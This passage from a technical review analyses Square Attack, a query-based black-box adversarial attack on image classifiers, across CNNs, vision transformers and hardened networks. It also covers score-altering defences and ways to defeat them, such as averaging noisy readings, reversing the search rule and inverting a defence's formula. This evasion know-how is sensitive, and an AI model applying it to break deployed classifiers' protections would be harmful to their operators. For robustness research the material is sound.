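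Andriushchenko and colleagues found a bug in the code for Bandits and used a corrected version in their comparison. Ilyas and colleagues had originally reported a failure rate of 8.4% on VGG-16-BN and an average of 370 queries per successful attack. In the new run, the failure rate was 2.0% and the average was 394. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the overall average fell by half, from about 1,180 to 590. The fix may not explain the whole change, since the two runs may also have differed in their images and settings. Still, the original figures would have overstated Square Attack's advantage over Bandits.

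### Aiming at one class

Targeted attacks need far more queries. On Inception v3, with the same perturbation budget but a limit of 100,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on every image and averaged 4,584 queries, about 23 times its untargeted average. The next best attack, the version of Meunier's evolution strategy that can give a tile any value, also succeeded on every image but averaged 6,662. Square Attack keeps its lead, unlike in the targeted L2 test, but the lead shrinks to a factor of about 1.5.

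An attack that needs fewer queries than another in untargeted tests can need more in targeted ones. Roith and colleagues ran their particle method on low-resolution perturbations with the same budget and limit. It had needed less than a third as many queries as NES in the untargeted test. In the targeted test, however, it averaged 14,478 queries on Inception v3 and failed on 3.5% of images, while NES averaged 10,164 and failed on 1.7%.

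A toy problem with two input values suggests a possible explanation. In it, the region that produced the chosen class was small and lay at the edge of the permitted set. Taking a weighted average of points inside the set tends to pull candidates inward, away from such a region. If the same happens with images, Square Attack avoids this pull under an L-infinity budget because its perturbation stays at the corners of the set throughout.

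### Tests in which gradients mislead

Gradient masking can make a white-box attack do worse than one that uses only the model's scores, because the gradient describes the loss only very close to an image and the attack has to move farther than that.

Suppose the margin depends on a single value z and equals 0.5 − 2z + 0.02·sin(500z). The sine term changes the margin by at most 0.02, but it dominates the slope at z = 0, which is −2 + 10 = 8. An attack that follows the gradient to reduce the margin therefore lowers z, and by z = −0.1 the margin has risen to 0.71. Random search might instead propose z = 0.1, where the margin is 0.29, and keep the change because the margin fell from 0.5. Random search compares only the two margin values, and the sine term hardly affects that comparison over a step this long.

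A defence could still defeat random search by making the margin flat across the whole region that a square can reach, because comparing two values would then give no information. Random search has an advantage over gradient-based attacks because small-scale roughness or flatness around the image, which is enough to ruin a gradient, usually leaves larger changes in the loss intact.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, but the attacks used an L2 budget. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 2.5, with 10,000 queries for the score-based attacks. Each restart of projected gradient descent is another run from a different random starting point.

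| Attack | What it uses | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | scores | 94.9% |
| SimBA | scores | 75.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 1 start | gradients | 69.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 10 restarts | gradients | 51.3% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 restarts | gradients | 36.0% |
| Bandits | scores | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | scores | 2.4% |

Someone who ran the gradient attack once would have concluded that the network classified more than two thirds of the images correctly under attack. The figure drops steadily with more restarts, which is a sign that it is unreliable, but even after 100 restarts it is still 15 times too high.

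SignHunter and SimBA do worse than a single run of gradient descent, so avoiding gradients is not enough by itself. A likely reason is that training against changes of 0.3 makes a network insensitive to smaller changes to a pixel. SignHunter spreads its budget evenly, which allows a change of only 0.09 to each of the 784 pixels. Square Attack concentrates its changes in peaks, and the same budget is enough to change 69 pixels by 0.3, or six pixels from black to white. This result is therefore probably partly due to the shape of the update, as well as to the comparison of losses.

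The gap is much narrower when the attack's budget matches the one used in training. On the public MNIST challenge, which uses a network of this kind with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, Roith and colleagues list robust accuracies of 89.62% for projected gradient descent, 91.47% for SignHunter and 92.76% for the 2017 winner of the challenge's black-box category, compared with 88.25% for Square Attack. The best white-box attack in their list does slightly better, at 88.0%. The network really is fairly robust to these changes, and the strong attacks all leave it with roughly the same accuracy.

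Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are related defences that train a network to keep its logits (raw scores) similar and small, respectively, without using adversarial examples. The tests below used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and all figures are robust accuracy.

| Defence | Data | Gradient descent, 1 start | Gradient descent, many restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
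| Clean logit pairing | MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing | CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

Square Attack shows that both MNIST defences are weaker than they look against a single run of gradient descent, where they seem fairly strong. But gradient descent with enough restarts does better than Square Attack in three of the four rows. In these cases the gradient was unreliable but still useful, and an evaluator with full access to the model could have found the weakness by running more restarts, without a score-based attack.

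Post-averaging, the last of these defences, classifies an image by averaging the network's outputs at random points around it. With a budget of 8/255, its designers' gradient attack left robust accuracy at 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, while Square Attack reduced it to 15.8% and 0.4%. The random points make the returned scores slightly noisy, but evidently not enough to spoil Square Attack's comparisons here. Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack as a check on such overestimates of robustness, and it is the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that uses no gradients.

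### Against hardened networks

Most of the original comparisons used ordinary networks and a fairly large budget of 0.05, about 13/255. In *RobustBlack* (2024, revised 2026), Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy argue that such tests are of little use for judging modern defences. They attacked nine ImageNet networks trained or built to resist attacks, using 5,000 images and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Their black-box attacks included methods that use surrogate models.

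The table gives success rates in percent for five of the networks. AutoAttack has full access to the network. The last column shows the best result among black-box attacks other than Square Attack. In all five cases it comes from SignFlip, which uses only the network's predicted label.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Best other black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 |
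| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

Square Attack outperforms every other black-box attack tested by a factor of at least 3.5, but it finds only 32% to 41% as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack. Its success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how robust these networks are, though it is the best estimate from any of the black-box attacks tested.

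The order is different on an undefended ResNet-50, where the surrogate-based attacks LGV, TREMBA and BASES succeeded on 90.1%, 89.6% and 81.1% of images. Djilani's group gives 79% for Square Attack, but describes this figure in one place as the success rate on the undefended network and in another as the rate when the budget rises to 16/255 and the query limit doubles. The first description is more plausible, because the results of Oe and colleagues at the same budget imply that Square Attack broke about 80% of the images that an ordinary ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

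The surrogates in the table's tests were ordinary networks, which have different weaknesses from hardened ones. When Djilani and colleagues used hardened surrogates instead, BASES's success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, overtaking Square Attack's. One of those surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design by the same developers. An attacker with a surrogate this similar to the target can do better than Square Attack, but many attackers won't have one.

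Surrogate-based attacks also lead the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. They report that most methods published before 2022 improved either the success rate or the number of queries but worsened the other, and that later attacks combining surrogates with queries improved both. The case for using Square Attack today is therefore strongest when the attacker has only the target's scores.

### Challengers with no surrogate

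Even in that case it no longer wins every comparison. Superpixel Attack and the version with learned square sizes both beat it on hardened networks in runs of 1,000 queries or fewer, though each keeps much of its design. RIBA, the reinforcement-learning attack by Krone and colleagues, departs further from it, and the results depend on the network and on the measure:

| Network and budget | Measure | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
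|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 8/255 | average queries | 233 | 147 | 107 |
| | median queries | 116 | 67 | 50 |
| ImageNet Inception v3, 0.05 | average queries | 1,567 | 221 | 239 |
| | median queries | 1,021 | 31 | 66 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16, 0.05 | average queries | 1,154 | 204 | 311 |
| | median queries | 690 | 102 | 79 |

Square Attack and RIBA both fooled every network on more than 99% of the images, so failures hardly affect their comparison. SimBA failed on 15% to 20% of the ImageNet images, so its true average number of queries is higher than the table shows.

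Krone's group also tried RIBA on a WideResNet, one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, RIBA fooled the network on 18 of 100 images, as many as projected gradient descent did. Unfortunately, they didn't run Square Attack on that network, even though RIBA has looked strongest on hard images.

RIBA can also submit several candidates at once. With batches of eight, it needed about 24 rounds on CIFAR-10 instead of 107 single queries, although it submitted more images in total. This helps an attacker whose main concern is waiting time. Krone and colleagues call this ability unique to their attack, but random search could also test eight squares at once against the same current image and keep the best one. A fair comparison in rounds would therefore need a batched Square Attack as well.

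Other recent papers use Square Attack as a benchmark. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) counts it among the most efficient score-based attacks and uses it as a baseline for ImageNet attacks on ResNet-50 and ViT-B. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes it as needing only "a few dozen queries". That description matches the median query counts on ordinary networks with a generous budget, but not the results on the hardened ResNet-50 at 4/255, where five attacks in six fail.

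*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares Square Attack with GS-PowerHP, a general-purpose optimizer, on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Square Attack succeeded on every image. GS-PowerHP did the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and fell short on ImageNet, but its perturbations were much smaller. Square Attack's perturbations had average sizes of 9.76, 9.85 and 49.94 on the three datasets, with almost no variation between images. An attack that always uses its full budget would produce these sizes if the budgets were 10, 10 and 50. The averages therefore reflect how much change the experimenters allowed rather than the smallest change the attack needs. Measuring that would require repeated runs with smaller and smaller budgets.

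## Do squares depend on convolution?

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed both the stripes and the squares with convolutional networks in mind. Vision transformers, which appeared after the attack, do not slide small filters across an image, yet Square Attack breaks them about as reliably as it breaks convolutional networks. The stripes probably depend heavily on convolution for their effect, but it is less clear whether the squares do.

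### Mapping what a network reacts to

Andriushchenko and colleagues support their choice of stripes by citing *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), which measured how much adding regular waves to images worsens a classifier's performance. Any image is a sum of such waves, each with a horizontal and a vertical frequency, meaning the number of cycles across and down the image.

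For each pair of frequencies, the researchers built the matching wave and scaled it to a fixed L2 length. They added it to each colour channel with a random sign and recorded the share of images the network then misclassified. That error rate sets the colour of one point on a map, with low frequencies at the centre and high frequencies at the edges.

On ImageNet, a normally trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to waves with an L2 norm of 15.7 at all but the lowest frequencies. Some of these waves cut its accuracy to less than 30%. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network showed a similar pattern. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, made the CIFAR-10 network much more robust to high-frequency waves but slightly less robust to the lowest-frequency ones.

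Yin and colleagues did not test stripes, but we can calculate where they fall on the map. A vertical stripe does not change from top to bottom, so its vertical frequency is zero. All the stripes therefore lie on one horizontal line through the centre. Their signs are random, so on average their energy (squared length) spreads evenly along that line. The main ImageNet map shows only the 63×63 lowest frequencies, which hold about 28% of the stripes' energy in an image 224 pixels wide.

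The stripes therefore contain a little of every horizontal frequency, which suits an attacker who doesn't know which frequencies a network is sensitive to. But we can't use the map to predict how well the stripes work, because the map uses single waves with an ℓ2 norm of 15.7. At ε = 0.05, the stripes have a norm of 11.2 in each channel, and a typical single wave within them has a norm of only about 1.1.

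Large squares have most of their energy near the centre of the map instead, where a normally trained network is least sensitive. A flat square 50 pixels wide has about 80% of its energy in waves with fewer than five cycles both horizontally and vertically. (When the square covers random stripes, this flat part makes up only half the energy of the change, and erasing the stripes makes up the other half.) The map therefore supports the stripes better than it supports large squares. It isn't strong evidence against squares, though, because the search keeps only squares that work on a particular image, while the map averages over waves that weren't chosen for any image.

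Large squares may work better against hardened networks. Yin's group found that gradient attacks on an adversarially trained network produced mostly low-frequency perturbations. This could help explain why AutoAttack's larger squares did better than the original schedule in short runs against hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, but no experiment has tested the connection.

### Why convolution favours waves

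*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) gives a mathematical reason for this sensitivity. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so it turns a wave into a stronger or weaker wave of the same frequency. For example, a 3×3 edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and +1 multiplies by 6 the amplitude of a vertical-stripe wave that repeats every four columns. It outputs zero for a flat area and for columns that alternate between two values.

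Stacking layers compounds these effects. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that for a linear convolutional network with a stride of 1 and edges that wrap around, the most damaging change of a given length is a single wave, whose strength can differ between channels. Real networks are not linear, so Tsuzuku and Sato also tested the idea by adding one fixed wave to every ImageNet photograph. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

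| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| One wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Signs of one wave, 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| One wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

The wave was the same for all four networks, with a frequency in the middle range, where they were most sensitive. It affected VGG-16 most. This fits the results for Square Attack's stripes, which alone fool VGG-16-BN on at least half of the images but ResNet-50 on fewer than half. Replacing each value of the wave with its sign moves the perturbation to a corner of the L-infinity cube, and at 10/255 this made it more effective on every network.

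Tsuzuku and Sato then repeated the mapping on smaller datasets with a network that had two fully connected layers of 1,000 units and no filters. It mostly lacked the sensitive frequencies they had found in convolutional networks. This is the most direct evidence that convolution makes networks vulnerable to patterns like the stripes. But they tried only one fully connected design, and such networks usually classify photographs much less accurately than convolutional ones, which weakens the comparison.

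In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured the frequencies in the gradient and found that they depend on the dataset and the training method as well as the architecture. The theory also concerns waves that fill the whole image. A square is a sum of many waves, and the proof gives no reason to prefer that particular sum.

### Filters with gaps

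Dilated convolutions partly test the filter argument for squares. A 3×3 filter with a dilation of 2 skips every other pixel, so its nine weights are spread over a 5×5 window. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked three networks with such filters at ε = 0.05. The attack needed an average of 86 queries on DRN-A-50, 57 on DRN-C-42 and 48 on DRN-D-38, with medians of 12, 7 and 6. On an ordinary ResNet-50 it needed an average of 73, with a median of 11.

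Their first layers are not dilated, but the test would be weak even if they were. A solid square 50 pixels wide covers all nine pixels of an ordinary 3×3 filter at 2,304 positions, and still does so at 2,116 positions when the filter has a dilation of 2. By the filter argument, a large square would therefore still have an advantage over scattered pixels.

Comparing the solid square with a loose grid would be more informative. If the attack spread the same 2,500 pixels over every other row and column of a 100×100 area, they would fill a filter with a dilation of 2 at 2,304 positions, slightly more than the solid square does. The filter argument therefore implies that the grid should do at least as well on such a network. The published test used only the standard squares, so it shows that the attack works on these networks but not why.

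### How squares meet patches

A vision transformer cuts the image into fixed patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Attention layers then combine information from all the patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224×224 image has 196 of them. The first step is still a kind of convolution, with a 16×16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time, so one can repeat the window count behind Proposition 3 for patches. The averages below assume that the attack places its squares uniformly at random.

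| Side of square | Complete 3×3 windows | Complete 16×16 patches, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,304 | 4.8 |
| 35 | 1,089 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 529 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 256 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 121 | 0 |

In a run of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink to 18 pixels wide at iteration 200 and to 13 at iteration 1,000, after which they are too small to cover a whole patch. If the attack depended on filling complete filters, it should slow down badly on a transformer at about this stage. Such a slowdown does not follow from the gradient argument, which requires only that neighbouring gradient values tend to have the same sign, whatever the architecture.

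Lining up changes with a transformer's patches may help an attacker. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) presents an attack for models that return only a label. It divides the image into blocks and changes the low-frequency content of each. On DeiT-T, a small transformer, the average L2 perturbation was 3.18 with 16×16-pixel blocks and 3.65 with 8×8 blocks. Alignment may not explain the whole difference, because the attack keeps 3/16 of the frequencies in each direction. For an 8×8 block that is 1.5, which has to be rounded, so the two block sizes also differ in how many values the attack can adjust.

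Square Attack places its squares without regard to the patch grid. A square 48 pixels wide would cover exactly nine patches if it lined up with the grid in both directions, but a randomly placed one does so only about once in 256 tries.

### Results on transformers

In ImageNet tests by Krone and colleagues at ε = 0.05, Square Attack needed a similar average number of queries on the convolutional Inception v3 (221) and the transformer ViT-B/16 (204), but its median was 31 on Inception v3 and 102 on ViT-B/16.

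The attack therefore starts more slowly on the transformer and then catches up. The medians and averages imply that the harder half of the images took an average of at least 411 queries on Inception and at most 407 on ViT-B/16. On the original schedule, at most about 3% of squares cover a whole patch after iteration 200. Some runs on the transformer went past that point, since the average was 204 queries, and the attack still broke 99.9% of the images. This is only weak evidence against the idea that squares must fill complete filters to be useful, because at most about one run in six can have reached iteration 1,000, when squares can no longer cover a whole patch.

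Krone's group attributes the slow start to the stripes, which Andriushchenko's group had chosen for convolutional networks. The Fourier results make this plausible, but Krone's group did not run the attack from a different starting point. Another possible cause is that the large early squares are less effective on a transformer.

Inception v3 is also unusually hard to attack for a convolutional network. In the original tests at the same budget, the attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16-BN. ViT-B/16 looks fairly resistant compared with those two. Average query counts differ by a factor of six among convolutional networks, far more than between Inception v3 and the transformer, so one can infer little about architecture from a single pair of networks.

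Accuracy is another difference, since ViT-B/16 classifies 81.1% of clean images correctly and Inception v3 77.3%. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, provide a closer match. They attacked four undefended networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 69.6% | 0.0% |
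| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 75.9% | 0.7% |
| ViT-tiny | transformer | 75.5% | 0.9% |
| ViT-small | transformer | 81.4% | 1.2% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-tiny are almost equally accurate, and their failure rates differ by two images in a thousand, which could easily be due to chance. Across the four networks, the failure rate is related to accuracy at least as closely as to architecture. Gu and colleagues describe all four as pretrained on ImageNet, which leaves open whether the transformers were also trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection.

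These low failure rates are hard to reconcile with the settings they list, which are a budget of 0.03, a limit of 100 iterations and first squares that cover 80% of the image. Krone's group used a larger budget and found that about half of the images on ViT-B/16 were still unbroken after 100 queries. The differences in models and square sizes are probably too small to explain this gap. The failure rates are therefore more useful for comparing the four networks than for judging how quickly the attack works.

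Square Attack also performs about equally well on hardened networks of both architectures. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, it found about a third as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack on both ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer. If squares were much less suited to transformers, we would expect a lower share on Swin-L.

### Perturbation spectra and transfer

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) found signs of a larger difference between the architectures. In its examples, gradient attacks on ResNet-50 produced mainly low-frequency perturbations, while the perturbations for transformers spread over the whole spectrum. If the gradients differ in the same way, neighbouring gradient values agree less often in a transformer, and a square of one colour loses part of its advantage.

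But the pattern depends on the attack. With an L1 budget, perturbations were spread more widely across frequencies for ResNets than for two of the plain transformers. Yin's group also found an even spread for a normally trained convolutional network. The spectra are therefore weak evidence about how well squares should work.

Aldahdooh and colleagues ran Square Attack for only 300 iterations, with budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, on 1,000 images that every network classified correctly. They then tested whether the adversarial examples also fooled other networks. Examples made on transformers often fooled convolutional networks, but examples made on convolutional networks fooled transformers much less often. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that the attack mainly disturbs local features, to which transformers are less sensitive.

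The stripes that begin every Square Attack perturbation could produce the same result, because they can fool a convolutional network whatever the attack's original target was. The stopping rule may add to the imbalance. An attack stops as soon as the margin falls below zero, so on an easily fooled network it ends after a few squares and leaves a perturbation that may be too weak to fool other networks. Adding random stripes to the same images without running the attack would show how much of the transfer comes from the stripes.

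Training data further complicates the comparison, because the plain transformers in this study were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while the convolutional networks were trained only on the standard ImageNet set. Aldahdooh's group reviews earlier studies that reach conflicting conclusions about whether transformers' robustness comes from large training sets or from their architecture.

### The comparison that is missing

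The shape ablation used only ResNet-50, and none of these transformer studies repeats it. They all test the complete attack, so their results cannot separate the effect of the squares from the effects of the stripes, the shared signs or the search rule.

Repeating the experiment on a transformer with similar accuracy and the same training data could distinguish between the two explanations for squares. If small filters explain why grouping pixels helps even when each pixel has its own random sign, that gain should be smaller on the transformer. The further gain from giving all the pixels in a square the same sign should remain wherever neighbouring gradient values still agree.

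## When the scores are noisy, altered or withheld

Square Attack keeps a square if adding it brings the measured margin below the stored one. The algorithm and its convergence proof assume that both margins are correct. A defender who controls the returned scores can make the margins wrong without retraining the network.

### One noisy comparison

Suppose a square lowers the true margin by 0.02, and every reading carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.05·√2, or about 0.071, so the search accepts the square about 61% of the time. It also accepts a square that raises the margin by 0.02 about 39% of the time. If helpful and harmful squares of this size are equally common, the search makes only about 22% as much progress per square as it would without noise.

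Noise is much less likely to make the attack reject a bigger improvement. The attack still accepts 99.8% of squares that lower the margin by 0.2, so noise hurts it most on difficult images, where it has to collect many small gains.

The 61% figure also applies only if the attack measures the current image again for each comparison, which takes a second query per square. Square Attack instead stores the reading it got when it accepted the image. Because it accepts only low readings, the stored value tends to be below the true margin. If it is 0.10 below, a real improvement of 0.02 is accepted only 5.5% of the time. After 1,000 squares that leave the true margin unchanged, the lowest reading is typically 0.16 too low, and the same improvement is accepted about once in 440 tries. By then the search makes few harmful moves because it makes few moves of any kind.

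The convergence proof relies on the search keeping the better of two points, so that g(x_{t+1}) ≤ g(x_t) + min{0, a}. Noise can make this inequality fail. If each reading is off by at most e, the search can keep a point that is worse by up to 2e, so the right-hand side needs an extra 2e. Carrying this through the proof adds 4e/(C̃γ_t) to the bound on the gradient. That term grows as the steps get shorter, but the theorem needs short steps to control curvature. Noise also breaks the weaker guarantee that the real attack accepts only finitely many squares, because the search can now return to images it has left.

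Noise can also end the attack too early. An image with a true margin of 0.05 gives a negative reading 16% of the time, which stops the attack even though the classifier will usually label the image correctly if queried again. Success rates against randomized defences can therefore be too high if an attack counts as successful at the first misclassification.

### Noise in the image

The earliest defences of this kind add noise to the submitted image before classifying it. Byun, Go and Kim did this with one line of code in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 75.5%, and doubling the noise lowered it to 73.9%.

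Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that the protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step. On a 224×224 colour image, noise of 0.01 has a Euclidean length of about 3.9. With ε = 0.05, Square Attack's updates shrink from a length of 8.7 to 0.5 during a full run, so the noise is shorter than the updates at the start and more than seven times as long by the end. An attacker could keep the squares large, but raising the size setting from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries.

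Their theorem covers attacks that estimate gradients, and it gives only an upper bound on the queries needed. As Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense*, a higher upper bound doesn't prove that an attack needs more queries.

Byun and colleagues describe two standard remedies for an attacker, which are to accept a candidate only if its reading is lower by at least some threshold and to average repeated readings. In the example above, the attack would need to average 34 readings of each image to choose correctly 95% of the time, or 68 queries per comparison.

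Byun and colleagues add that averaging may not recover the original score, because networks are nonlinear. In their example, the score is the sum of the squared pixel values, and noise of 0.01 raises it by about 15 on average for an ImageNet-sized image. But a bias affects random search only if it changes the order of the scores. Here the noise adds the same amount to every image's average, so a search that compares two averages would still choose correctly.

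Results for input noise vary widely. Gu and colleagues found that adding noise raised Square Attack's failure rate from 0.7% to 36.2% on ResNet-50 and from 1.2% to 72.0% on the transformer ViT-small, while lowering accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Randomly swapping the position labels of some of ViT-small's patches raised the failure rate to 92.6% without reducing accuracy. But these attacks ran for only 100 iterations, and none was adapted to the defence.

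In longer runs with noise of 0.01, Fu's group found that a WideResNet-50 classified 46.4% of the images correctly after 2,500 queries. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that the attack broke 83.5% of images on a ResNet-50 within 1,000 queries. The query limit cannot explain the gap, because the attack broke more images with fewer queries, so the gap probably comes from the networks or from details of the code. A little randomness is not always enough to protect a network, as Square Attack's success against post-averaging had already shown in 2020.

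### A random multiplier

*Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, multiplies all the logits by the same random number m, drawn anew for each query, and leaves the image unchanged. The highest logit stays the highest, so accuracy does not change, but the margin the attacker reads is m times the true one.

Suppose the true margin is 2, the stored reading used m = 1, and a square lowers the true margin to 1.5. The attack accepts the square only if 1.5m is less than 2, so m must be below 1.33. If m is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, this happens 8.8% of the time. If the upper limit is 1,000 instead, the chance falls below 0.1%.

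The table gives Square Attack's success rates with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The first three networks classify CIFAR-10 images and the last classifies ImageNet photographs. The accuracy loss applies only to input noise.

| Network | No defence | Input noise of 0.02 | Accuracy cost of noise | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 79.0% | 3.4 points | 59.9% | 43.1% |
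| VGG-16 | 100% | 55.1% | 0.5 points | 34.4% | 21.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100% | 76.0% | 4.0 points | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 75.5% | 2.1 points | 59.6% | 48.5% |

These rates come from 1,000 images per dataset. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the two ResNet-18 rates were about 10 points higher, at 69.3% and 53.0%.

On ResNet-50 with the wider range, successful attacks took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. The ordinary attack breaks about half the images on such a network within its first 11 queries. The multiplier seems to stop nearly all attacks that need a longer search, but not these early successes. It cannot hide a success, because a negative margin stays negative whatever the value of m.

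The defence is much weaker against an attacker who averages repeated readings. The typical error in one reading is 58% of the average reading, and averaging 100 readings reduces it to about 6%. On ResNet-18 with the wider range, the success rate rose from 36% with single readings to 73% with averages of 100. With this averaging, successful attacks took about 2,000 queries, or only 20 averaged readings.

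An attack that needs fewer queries may exist, because the paper assumes that the attacker receives the scaled logits, and their ratios do not depend on m. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 2 and the gap between the highest and lowest is 4, a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the logits by four gives a margin of 8 and a gap of 16, so the ratio is still 0.5. Random search could minimize this ratio instead of the margin, with one query per square, since both become negative together. The published adaptive tests only use averaging, so they don't show how well this would work. If a service returned rounded probabilities instead of logits, large multipliers would push most of them to 0 or 1 and destroy the information.

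### Scores altered by a fixed rule

Averaging repeated queries doesn't help an attacker if the same image always gets the same scores. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) therefore alters the margin by a fixed rule. In its main version, the returned margin rises and falls like a sine wave as the true margin drops, so a search that only accepts lower margins gets stuck in a trough.

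Two groups defeated the defense in 2026, both by reversing the acceptance rule when the search stopped making progress, so that it accepted increases in the loss until it stalled again. In *Random Logit Scaling*'s tests, this raised Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 46% to 81%.

In February 2026, Fu and colleagues responded with their own defence. It divides the margin into intervals of length 6 and each interval into narrow bands. The bands alternate between two lines, one on which the returned value rises with the true margin and one on which it falls. The table applies the defence to five images, using Fu and colleagues' settings and starting from a true margin of 9.9.

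| True margin | Line | Returned margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | rising | 10.53 | current image |
| 9.8 | falling | 6.66 | keep, correctly |
| 9.5 | falling | 6.75 | discard, wrongly |
| 9.4 | rising | 10.18 | discard, wrongly |
| 10.5 | falling | 6.45 | keep, wrongly |

Once the attack accepts an image on a falling line, every image in the same interval with a lower true margin has a higher returned margin, so the attack rejects it. The search can escape only with a square that takes the true margin below 6, into the next interval.

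The researchers tested the defence on three ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Besides the ordinary rule, they tried reversing direction, accepting worse images half the time, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse images with a probability that falls over time. Annealing did best against the defence. The table gives the percentage of initially correctly classified images that each network still classified correctly after the attack.

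| Network | Ordinary rule, no defence | Ordinary rule, defended | Annealing, no defence | Annealing, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6 | 72.3 | 58.1 | 60.9 |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1 | 76.4 | 61.5 | 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 81.4 |

Annealing is a weak attack even on undefended networks, where it fails on 58% to 78% of the images. The last column, which Fu and colleagues treat as the defence's worst case, therefore gives little evidence of how the defence would hold up against a stronger attack.

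A better attack, which none of the four tactics uses, would be to invert the formula. Between 6 and 12, returned values above 7.8 always come from a rising line and values below 7.8 from a falling one, so a reading of 6.66 must come from a true margin of 9.8. An attacker who knows the interval length and the value where the lines meet can recover the exact margin from a single query, and Square Attack then runs as if there were no defence. The protection therefore depends on keeping those two numbers secret, but an attacker might be able to work them out from the places where the readings jump.

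Javeri and colleagues proposed a less predictable rule in October 2026. Their defence uses the network's gradients to choose the returned probabilities, so that the margin the attacker sees slopes in a different direction from the true one. It keeps the predicted label and adds about 15% to the computing time, but the returned probabilities can be far from the originals. For ImageNet images, the absolute changes add up to 0.58 on average.

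With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, it cut the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but the older AAA defence cut it further, to 26.7%.

The theory behind the defence concerns the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores. For a very small step in a random direction, the probability that the true loss and the altered loss change in opposite directions is this angle divided by 180°. On CIFAR-10 images, the average angle during an attack was 25° to 28°, so the attack would make a wrong decision about 15% of the time. That seems too few errors to explain such a large drop in the attack's success. The theorem assumes normally distributed directions, and its guarantee weakens as the steps get longer, so it may not apply to large squares.

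Javeri and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten readings broke 24.0% of the images and reversing direction broke 30.1%. They report 30.1% as the worst case, although the ordinary attack broke 33.8%. Averaging identical answers only wastes queries, and the reversal attack targets AAA's wave pattern, so the defence has not yet been tested against an attack designed for it.

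### Labels and comparisons

The three 2026 defences preserve the predicted label, so they don't protect against attacks that use only the label, though those attacks are usually much slower.

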